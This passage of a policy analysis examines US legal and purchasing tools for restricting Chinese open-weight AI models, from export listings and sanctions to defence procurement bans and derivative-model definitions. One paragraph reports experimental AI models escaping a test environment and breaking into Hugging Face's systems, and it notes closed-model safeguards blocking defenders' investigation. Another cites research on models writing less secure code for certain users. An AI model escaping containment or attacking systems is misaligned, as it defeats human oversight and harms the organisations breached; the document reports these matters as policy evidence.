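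The government has been reluctant to list more developers. In 2025 an interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters report that Stan summarises. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. Committee approval normally leads to a listing, but by June 2026 the administration had not listed the companies because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing.

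Those concerns have not stopped the administration from tightening chip controls. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in a year amid a fragile trade truce (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Eight days later, Commerce added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre business, to the Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported that officials suspected them of diverting AI chips to China. The listing does not affect Alibaba's Qwen models, which American companies may still download.

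### The power over technology from foreign adversaries

Executive Order 13873 is a better fit for restricting foreign models because it concerns technology coming into the country. Trump signed the order in May 2019, declaring a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It authorised the Commerce Department to block transactions that pose an unacceptable risk.

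The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) finalized the procedures for these reviews. The reviews apply to technology designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by anyone under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. In practice this mostly means Chinese technology, as Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025) notes. Commerce may forbid a transaction or allow it on conditions, and may act against one supplier or a whole class of products.

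The Commerce Department has restricted foreign software before. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already in use. In January 2025 it issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian components and software in internet-connected cars. Kaspersky's customers faced no penalty for keeping the software, but antivirus protection soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model keeps working without help from its developer, so a ban on the developer alone would achieve much less.

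Commerce would have to restrict American intermediaries to have much effect on open models, and hosting providers would be the easiest to reach. The order covers acquiring, importing, installing and using foreign technology, and a company that hosts DeepSeek's weights does at least some of these. The transaction must also involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A host that pays DeepSeek nothing could argue that there is no such interest, but Commerce could reply that DeepSeek claims rights in the model through its licence.

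Commerce's rules treat hosting apps for consumers to download as a kind of transaction, so the department could also use them against an app store that offers Moonshot's own Kimi app. It could try the same argument against Hugging Face. An individual's download might count as an acquisition, but Commerce would rarely know about it.

The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, so the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials also limits it. This did little to hinder restrictions on car parts, but anyone hosting open weights would have a serious argument that the weights are protected. Axios reported that Commerce nonetheless circulated draft rules within the administration in the summer of 2025 that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

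The president could also use the 1977 act to impose sanctions on a developer. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal in its property, which rules out most payments and contracts. They would hurt a developer that sells API access to Americans most. Their effect on someone who uses free weights and never contacts the developer is uncertain, and would depend partly on whether the Treasury treated a published licence as the developer's property and partly on the Berman Amendment.

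Large hosts could be more exposed to blocking sanctions on Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American company could not sign such an agreement with a developer under blocking sanctions without the Treasury's permission.

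### The argument over Kimi K3

Restricting Chinese open models became an active policy question in July 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that independent rankings placed Kimi K3 first, second or third, although Moonshot wrote that it trailed the most powerful closed models. Kimi K3 was also much cheaper than comparable American models.

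On 22 July, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of running a platform for large-scale distillation of American models. The administration took care not to attack open models in general. Kratsios described legitimate distillation, which developers use to make smaller, more efficient models, as vital to open innovation, but objected to covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that engage in such copying.

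Officials claimed that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect Moonshot's Kimi K3. The dates support this, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before Kimi K3, and the government's own export restrictions made it unavailable for more than two of those weeks. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI would gain from restrictions on a cheap competitor. But none of this rules out distillation of earlier American models.

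According to Axios, the administration had considered four measures against Chinese open models in 2025:

- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- using Commerce's supply-chain powers against their models
- having the NSA and the National Cyber Director publish a security warning about Chinese laboratories
- requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches

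Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and security hawks had more influence.

The liability proposal might have had much the same effect on hosts as a ban. Nobody can guarantee that a large language model is secure, whoever made it, so a cautious host would probably drop Chinese models or charge much more for them. The White House would also have needed a legal basis. Commerce's supply-chain powers might allow security conditions, but making hosts compensate their customers for breaches would probably require an act of Congress.

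A warning would be easier to issue because it forbids nothing. Large companies might still act on it, since a breach would be much harder to explain to customers and insurers if they had ignored the NSA's advice. One of Axios' sources described the approach emerging in July as "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned purchasing rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies.

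The administration was still divided. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. The Standard's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* quoted his complaint about a "Kimi Panic". According to Zhou, the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October.

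### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically distilling American models. According to MeriTalk, the agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

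The advisory is more specific than OSTP's April memorandum. It lists the models each company targeted and explains how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also gave distillation more importance than the memorandum did, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

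The numbers alone do not prove this last point. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions are a small fraction. But a fairly small set of a stronger model's answers can be very useful late in training, when a developer teaches its model to reason or write code. The advisory is good evidence of large-scale extraction, but weaker evidence that the Chinese models would be poor without it, the claim that Lambert and Ball dispute.

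The advisory has no legal force and imposes no duty on a business that runs Qwen. It concerns how the companies obtained their abilities, whereas the warning officials considered in 2025 was meant to discourage Americans from using Chinese models. It could still provide the factual basis for later listings or sanctions.

### A bill to punish distillation

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would create a formal process for handling such accusations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April, and in June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding its text to another House bill. Congress does not appear to have passed it in either form, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends.

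The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to copy it or to train or improve another model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
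- It breaks terms of use that forbid training other models on the outputs.

Abusive requests look much like ordinary ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding them to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", PBS reported. Officials would need to infer the purpose of queries from clues such as their volume and pattern, the coordinated use of several accounts, or how closely they matched another model's development schedule.

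Commerce would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign businesses that supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would then publish a list of attackers and set up a confidential channel for American developers to report attacks. A government committee would vote on whether to add offenders and their affiliates to the Entity List, but only for attacks after Commerce's first assessment. The president could also impose blocking sanctions, including for earlier attacks.

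The third condition gives American companies a lot of influence over who counts as an attacker. A foreign developer could end up on the list for breaking a contract term that an American competitor wrote, even if it used its real name and paid for every query. The bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign organisation that carries out such an attack, not only Chinese ones.

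The bill's penalties might deter future distillation, which IAPS argues the industry's own defences cannot do sufficiently. The bill would do little about models that are already public. Its main penalties don't forbid Americans from downloading or using a model that an attacker trained, and GLM-5.3 reached the American market even though its developer was on the Entity List.

Just Security argues that a company with a complaint about intellectual property should go to the US International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. The commission would require evidence and give the accused company a hearing. But in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers only physical articles, not files sent electronically. Unless Congress changes the law, the commission probably cannot stop anyone from downloading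 model weights.

### What the House committees found

The two House committees began a joint investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. In July they added the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings and met federal agencies, AI developers and academic researchers. They published their report on 20 November.

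It gives an unusually detailed account of how American companies use Chinese models. Much of it appears in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026):

- **Airbnb** runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash** had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but DoorDash could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.
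- **Anysphere** built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to the Chinese developers. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data directly to China. Running them this way also makes their use hard to track, because there are no sales to count.

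Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's finding that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on the leading website for open models. Lawfare reported that on OpenRouter, which directs requests to many different models, Chinese open models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Neither number covers companies that run their own copies privately, as Airbnb does.

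Cost explains much of this. Notebookcheck compared DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens, with GPT-5.5, at $5. The comparison exaggerates the advantage because V4 Flash is less capable, but AISI also found Chinese models much cheaper when it compared models on tasks that both could solve. The committees found that the best American open model came only tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the report.

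The committees see a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is a useful warning about hidden dependence, since a company can rename a model and build it into other products. But the committees' own evidence suggests that models are often easier to replace than telecoms equipment. DoorDash could abandon most of its Chinese models almost at once, faster than any rural carrier could replace its radio masts.

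The security evidence is also mixed. The report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found more flaws in code from Chinese models when the user appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws deliberately, according to Open Source For You. A company could reasonably respond by checking the code more carefully, which it should do with any model's output.

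The investigation covered only three companies, which the committees called "illustrative, not exhaustive". It shows convincingly that large American businesses depend on Chinese models for everyday work, but it cannot show how common that is elsewhere in the economy or how often it leads to harm.

### What the committees recommended

The committees made 12 recommendations. They want the government to help build American alternatives, evaluate Chinese models systematically, and keep those models out of federal systems and contract work. They would also bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. This ban would go further than limits on the government's own purchases because it would bind private operators.

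In *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), from the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees' chairmen called for tailored safeguards in sensitive uses and did not focus on a general ban. They accepted that companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models, including lower costs and less dependence on a few closed providers.

The committees proposed a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Cursor's customers would have learned from such a list that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model. The list would be only as reliable as the seller's records, however. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model knows which one it started from, but may not know whether that model's developer had trained it on another model's outputs.

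The committees also want the government and companies to share information about threats, and to penalise those who illicitly distil American models. They called for scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. These firms reportedly earn about $500 million a year from these sales. A rule on selling data would be easier to enforce than a rule on downloads, because American sellers keep records of customers and contracts.

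### China's own draft controls

China's government may restrict Chinese models more effectively than the US government can. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs.

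China's draft AI export rules exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, much as the US Export Administration Regulations exclude published technology. Licensing would be simpler for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

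Because of the exemption, the draft would not affect the Chinese weights Americans already have. Its effect on future releases is less clear, because they would still need a simplified licence, and officials could refuse one for an especially powerful model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the draft appeared, so the proposal has not stopped open releases so far.

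If Beijing started holding back its strongest models, it would keep their weights from becoming public, which an American restriction cannot do. American companies that had built products on Qwen or Kimi could keep their existing copies but might not get better ones. This possibility supports the House committees' warning about dependence, but not necessarily their proposed restrictions.

### The critics' case

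Critics of restrictions argue first that a ban could not be enforced. Chan told Open Source For You that banning China's open models is "ultimately impossible" because their weights are freely available online. A ban would indeed be unenforceable against individuals, but companies such as Airbnb and the large cloud providers would obey a clear rule. A restriction on businesses could therefore greatly reduce everyday commercial use while barely affecting criminals, the people most likely to misuse the models.

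Restrictions would also raise costs for American companies. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter on 22 July calling the loss of foreign open models a "tax on intelligence". According to the Atlantic Council, the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. The survey was not limited to Chinese models, so it does not show how many start-ups a restriction would affect. Those affected would be at a disadvantage to competitors abroad, which would keep access to every model.

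Fewer open models would also put less downward pressure on the prices of closed ones. OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined the Y Combinator letter, even though two of them sell leading closed models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban but favoured targeted controls based on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

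Restricting Chinese open models could also hurt cyber defenders. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but safeguards that could not distinguish investigators from attackers blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. GLM-5.2's developer was on the Entity List at the time, so a rule cutting off access to listed companies' models would have prevented Hugging Face from using it.

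These arguments are strong against a general ban but weaker against conditions for sensitive uses. Just Security's article proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. If a Chinese developer refused to submit its model, an American host could submit the weights once they were public. Another Just Security article, which favours restricting Chinese models, also proposes starting with neutral tests. It predicts that cloud providers and large buyers will adopt the standards voluntarily and that agencies will later write them into contracts. Such tests would measure a model's risks, so nobody would have to decide whether it was Chinese.

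### Applying the tools to hosts and modified models

The government can easily find an American hosting provider that serves Kimi K3.1 Pro (case 3), but it may have much more difficulty identifying an American company that sells a product built on a modified Chinese model (case 4), as Anysphere did with Composer 2.

| Tool | Host of a Chinese model (case 3) | Product built on a modified Chinese model (case 4) |
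|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May keep hosting, but needs a licence to send the developer controlled items | May keep selling, with the same limit |
| Supply-chain rules under Order 13873 | Could forbid hosting or set conditions | Could apply if the rules covered derivatives |
| Blocking sanctions | Would stop payments and contracts with the developer | Little clear effect if the seller has no dealings with the developer |
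| Liability for hosts | Would raise costs and might end hosting | Would apply only if the seller or its supplier counts as a host |
| September advisory | Creates no duty | Creates no duty |
| H.R. 8283 | Would penalise the developer, not the host | Would penalise the developer, not the seller |
| AI bill of materials | Would add little if the host already names the model | Would reveal the base model to customers |
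| China's draft controls | Could limit future versions | Could limit future base models |

For case 3, a supply-chain rule with security conditions is the most practical instrument. The Commerce Department could require hosts to isolate the model from the open internet, test it for hijacking and report serious incidents. Hosts could meet these conditions, whereas they could not guarantee that a model is secure. Extending the rule to American models would require a new law, because Executive Order 13873 covers only technology connected with foreign adversaries.

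Case 4 depends on how the government defines a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A rule could cover any product containing weights derived from a Chinese model, even if an American company had changed them heavily. The government could apply such a rule to Composer 2 only if Anysphere disclosed the base model or someone recognised it.

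Distillation makes it harder to define which models count as Chinese. If the rule ignored distillation, a company could train a new model on Qwen's answers and sell it as American. If the rule counted such a model as Chinese, officials would have to trace training data that the seller may not have kept. They would also have to explain why the same test would not make a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers American.

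## Government purchasing rules for open models

Deciding which models count as Chinese is just as hard for government purchasing rules as for rules on private parties, but purchasing rules are much easier to defend legally. An agency that refuses to run Qwen does not stop anyone from publishing, downloading or selling it, so the export rules' exclusion for published material is not an obstacle, and the First Amendment mostly isn't either. Congress can also attach conditions to the money it provides, and a company that dislikes them can decline the contract.

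The government can use an open model without buying it. An employee with suitable hardware can download the weights for free, and a contractor can build a product on them without paying the developer. A rule that covers only spending would miss both cases, so an effective rule also has to cover use.

### Rules already in force

Individual agencies issued the first bans. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use the company's products. One obvious concern was that DeepSeek's app and website, unlike downloaded weights, send what users type to servers in China.

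Congress then included a ban in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which Trump signed in December 2025. The provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI that DeepSeek developed, including successors, and any AI from its parent company, High Flyer, or from a business that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 per cent of. Contractors may not use such AI on department contracts.

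Section 1532 is more lenient towards other Chinese developers. It only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against risky AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company". That term covers AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' unmitigated control, and companies on certain government lists of restricted foreign firms. If the Secretary issues the guidance, contractors have to follow it too. In June 2026 a Senate committee proposed making the guidance compulsory, which suggests the Secretary had not issued it by then. Without the guidance, section 1532 does not stop a defence contractor from using Qwen or Kimi.

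The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing and evaluation, counterterrorism and other operations, or mission-critical work. These exceptions are sensible, since the military needs to study models that its opponents may use. But getting an individual waiver could take too long in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face.

The same act prohibits intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The law firm Freshfields says the restrictions apply to contractors working for defence or intelligence agencies, who must now investigate an AI product's origins and ownership.

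The act also requires a Defense Department team to produce a framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models from any country, with standards for performance, testing and security, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is not used solely for research or testing. An open model that a small team runs on its own server could easily escape assessment.

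Civilian agencies have looser rules. The White House budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to favour products developed and produced in the United States and to avoid depending on a single supplier. M-25-21, on using AI, tells them to share their custom-built AI code with other agencies. Neither memorandum bans Chinese models by name, and it is unclear whether an American adaptation of a Chinese model qualifies for the preference for American products.

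### What Congress is considering

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to the whole executive branch. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2025. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with risks in the government's supply chains, would track AI developed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to MeriTalk. The government would publish a list of the models and update it every 180 days, as The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) reported.

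The bill would bar agencies from buying or using AI on the list without an exception, such as one for research or counterterrorism (SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*). A company could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary influences it, according to CDO Magazine.

A list of models would soon be out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2, so a model could be released and replaced between updates to the list. A list of developers would last longer, but officials would still have to find the American products built on those developers' weights.

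Congress does not appear to have passed either the bill or the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which dates only from October 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless they pass first.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 is more likely to become law, because Congress passes a defence act every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported the bill on 15 June 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and negotiators may still change it. A year earlier, they dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before the final vote, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

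According to the text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), section 1651 would change the existing ban in four ways:

- It would add ten developers by name: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu (Z.ai) and 01.AI.
- It would ban derivative models based on any named developer's AI.
- It would require the Secretary to issue the guidance on other risky companies, and give contractors 90 days to comply.
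- It would widen the term "covered artificial intelligence company" to include anyone who provides a derivative of a covered company's model.

The Senate bill's list of names omits StepFun, even though the September advisory accused it of distilling American models. The ban would therefore apply to StepFun only through the Secretary's guidance.

The bill's timing also looks like a drafting error. The 90-day period applies only to AI that the guidance covers. For the named developers, the bill keeps the original deadline for contractors, which passed in January 2026. Read literally, the bill would put a contractor who uses Qwen for defence work in breach on the day it became law.

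### What would count as a derivative model

Under section 1651, a model is a derivative if its "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come wholly or "in material part" from another model. The bill lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, merging and any other way of adapting a model. The mention of distillation suggests that "training outputs" means another model's answers used as training material.

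| Example | Section 1532 today | With section 1651 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, fine-tuned and renamed | Probably banned | Banned |
| Moonshot model, fine-tuned and renamed | Allowed unless the Secretary's guidance covers it | Banned |
| Merge of American and Chinese weights | Unclear, even for DeepSeek weights | Banned if the Chinese part is "material" |
| American model trained partly on a Chinese model's answers | Probably allowed | Banned if the Chinese part is "material" |
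| Contractor's coding assistant runs on a Chinese model, but its product contains no AI | Banned for defence work if the model is DeepSeek's | Banned for defence work if any named developer made the model |

The new definition would work best for renamed models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A supplier could argue today that Perplexity, not DeepSeek, developed R1 1776, but Section 1651 would rule out that argument. The section would also cover Anysphere's Composer 2, which is based on a Moonshot model.

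Merges are harder to classify. The simplest kind averages the corresponding weights of two models, which generally works only if both descend from the same base. A merge might combine an American company's version of Meta's Llama with a Chinese company's. Most of the merged model would come from Meta, but the Chinese company's changes could account for its best abilities. The bill does not specify whether "material" refers to the share of the weights or to their effect, and it gives no percentage for either.

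Distillation causes the most problems because American developers also distill Chinese models. Nvidia trained its 2025 Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. If those answers were a material part of the training, the Pentagon could not use the models, even though Nvidia is one of the main American publishers of open weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's answers. Under existing law, these count as DeepSeek's AI because DeepSeek developed them, although it started from Meta's weights.

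The wider definition of a covered company could also include American businesses. AMD's conversions of Chinese models to suit its chips might count, because such work commonly involves quantization, which is on the bill's list. An American cloud company could become a covered company by hosting a compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not by hosting the original. The label alone would not bar the company from defence work, since the Secretary would still have to find a national security risk. Even so, the label would give the company's lawyers a good reason to avoid Chinese models.

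A narrower definition would fit the security concern better. Fine-tuning may leave a hidden flaw in Qwen's weights intact, so it makes sense to treat a fine-tuned Qwen model as Qwen. A model trained from scratch on Qwen's outputs contains none of those weights. It could still learn flaws, such as insecure coding, but testers can check for those directly. Congress could ban models that contain Chinese weights, and require disclosure and testing for models trained on the outputs of Chinese models.

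The coding assistant raises a different question because the contractor uses it to do the work but doesn't deliver it. Section 1532 forbids using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract". An engineer who writes missile software with a DeepSeek-based assistant breaks that rule even if the finished software contains no AI. The company's commercial division may still use the assistant for other customers. It is much less clear how the rule applies when both divisions share code that the assistant wrote.

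### How officials could check a model's origin

The cheapest way to find out where a model came from is to ask the seller. In July 2025 a senator proposed making defence contractors certify facts about the data sources behind their AI, according to the Congressional Record (2025). A company that knowingly lies to win a federal contract can face heavy penalties under the False Claims Act, so certification should deter deliberate fraud. It does little when the seller does not know the model's origin.

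Section 1652 of the Senate bill would require much more detail. Before winning or renewing a defence contract for goods or services that use AI, a company would have to submit a bill of materials giving each model's name, supplier, licence, origin and "lineage", meaning the models it descends from. The company would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The list would have to cover AI tools for developers, including add-ons to code editors, so it could reveal the use of a Chinese coding assistant. But the company might not have to submit a list if the goods or services themselves don't use AI.

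The bill would also require sellers to disclose the origin, creator and country of every dataset used to train or fine-tune the models. Few sellers of products built on open weights could do this, because most developers of open models do not disclose their training data in that detail. A contractor building on Amazon's Ergo, for example, would have to get the information from Amazon. Developers of closed models know what they trained on and could tell the government confidentially. Unless officials accept partial answers, the requirement could push contractors away from American open models, even though it is meant to expose Chinese ones.

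Officials could check some claims about a model's origin. They can recognise an exact copy of a published model, even under a new name, by comparing file hashes, which act as digital fingerprints. Any change to a file alters its hash, but a fine-tuned model's weights usually remain close to those of its base model, and software can measure the similarity. Both methods require access to the weights. A seller that offers its model only through an API may refuse to provide them, so the agency's contract would need to include a right to inspect them.

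These checks become less reliable the more a developer changes a model. Pruning and repeated merging make the weights harder to match, and distillation may leave nothing to match because the new model can have a different design. Officials could then examine only the model's behaviour. A model identifying itself as Qwen is weak evidence that it was derived from Qwen, because many models train on web pages that contain other chatbots' answers.

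Agencies enforcing a purchasing rule can therefore identify copies and lightly modified models fairly well. To identify distilled models, they depend almost entirely on the seller's records, which is another reason not to base a ban on distillation.

### Buying American open models

The government can also use its purchasing to favour American open models. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, made Meta's Llama models available to agencies through its government-wide AI agreements. Llama's weights were already free, so GSA had no price to negotiate. Instead, it checked that the models met federal requirements, so each agency should not have to repeat that work.

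The Senate's defence bill would expand the choice of models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. Section 1646 calls for a four-year strategy by September 2027, with yearly targets for adding models from large and small companies. The section gives no preference to open-weight models, but it could help small American developers of open models because the strategy must address the technical, security and contractual barriers that keep small businesses out.

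Hedlin wants the agencies that benefit most from hosting and customising their own models to prefer secure, high-performing American open models over closed ones. The proposal builds on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models.

The case for buying open models is strongest where an agency has to keep control of the model. A veterans' hospital system might want to fine-tune a model on medical records it cannot send elsewhere, and a military unit might need one that works without an internet connection. Holding the weights would also protect the agency from a sudden loss of access like the one Anthropic's customers suffered in June 2026. Licence conditions, such as Amazon's acceptable use policy for Ergo, would still apply.

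A preference for open models would be harder to defend for ordinary office work, where a closed service may be better and easier to run. It would also be in tension with the administration's other instructions. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", as Basumallik and colleagues quote it. The most advanced American models are closed, so an agency following a strict preference might have to accept a noticeably weaker product.

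Much of the money might also go to someone other than the developer, because an agency that uses free weights pays for computers, hosting and technical support. Amazon can earn some of this money because it hosts Ergo itself, but a start-up may get nothing if an agency runs its model on another company's cloud. A purchasing preference would bring developers users and a reputation more reliably than income. Hedlin's separate idea, an advance market commitment, would pay developers directly.

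A sensible preference for American open models would apply only when an agency needs to hold or modify the weights, and would let the agency choose a closed model if no American open model passed its tests. It would also give agencies a lawful alternative before they had to stop using Chinese models.

### How far the rules reach into private companies

The current ban barely affects an American company that sells a product built on a modified Chinese model (case 4), unless the model is DeepSeek's. Section 1651 would change that for companies that sell to the Pentagon or its contractors. Anysphere, for example, could keep selling Composer 2 to most customers, but defence contractors could not use it for government work. Anysphere would have to offer them a model with a different base or lose their business.

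The effect could spread beyond defence work. A large contractor may find it simpler to ban Chinese models throughout the company than to keep separate tools for each project, and may demand the same of its suppliers. A start-up that hopes to win a defence contract has a reason to choose an American base model from the beginning. DoorDash's evidence to the House committees suggests that switching models would often be quick, but that replacing a deeply embedded one could take twice as long as the bill's grace period.

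Very little would change for companies without defence business. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer guests, and a hosting provider (case 3) could keep serving Kimi to commercial customers.

Freshfields compares the AI ban to section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, which targeted Huawei and other Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. One part of section 889 goes further than the AI ban by forbidding agencies to contract with any company that uses the equipment as an important part of any of its systems, even if that use is unrelated to government work. A similar rule for AI would force every federal contractor, including the big cloud companies, to choose between Chinese models and government business. This could end much of the commercial hosting of Chinese models without banning it.

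Such a rule would bring back most of the objections to a general ban, especially the cost to American companies. It would also be easier to challenge in court than a limit on the government's own use. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's constitutional challenge to section 889, but that ruling did not depend on free speech. A contractor that lost its government work because it ran Chinese weights in an unrelated business could raise the free-speech arguments that the current, narrower ban largely avoids.

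## Public money and other support for American open models

A purchasing preference can bring an open model more users, but someone still has to pay for its training. Officials often call for more American open models. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that developing them was key to pushing back against Chinese AI, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). But money has been harder to find, and most federal support so far has gone to scientific research, in sums well below what a leading developer spends on its models.

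### Why free weights are hard to pay for

A developer pays for training before it has any customers. It can recover that cost on a closed model by charging more than the model costs to run. If the model is open, any company with servers can sell the same service without having paid for the training.

In a hypothetical example, processing a million tokens costs $1.00 in computing, and the developer must charge $1.50 to recover its training costs over the model's life. A hosting provider that downloaded the weights for free can charge $1.10 and still make a profit. If the developer matches that price, it earns 10 cents toward its training costs instead of the 50 cents it needs.

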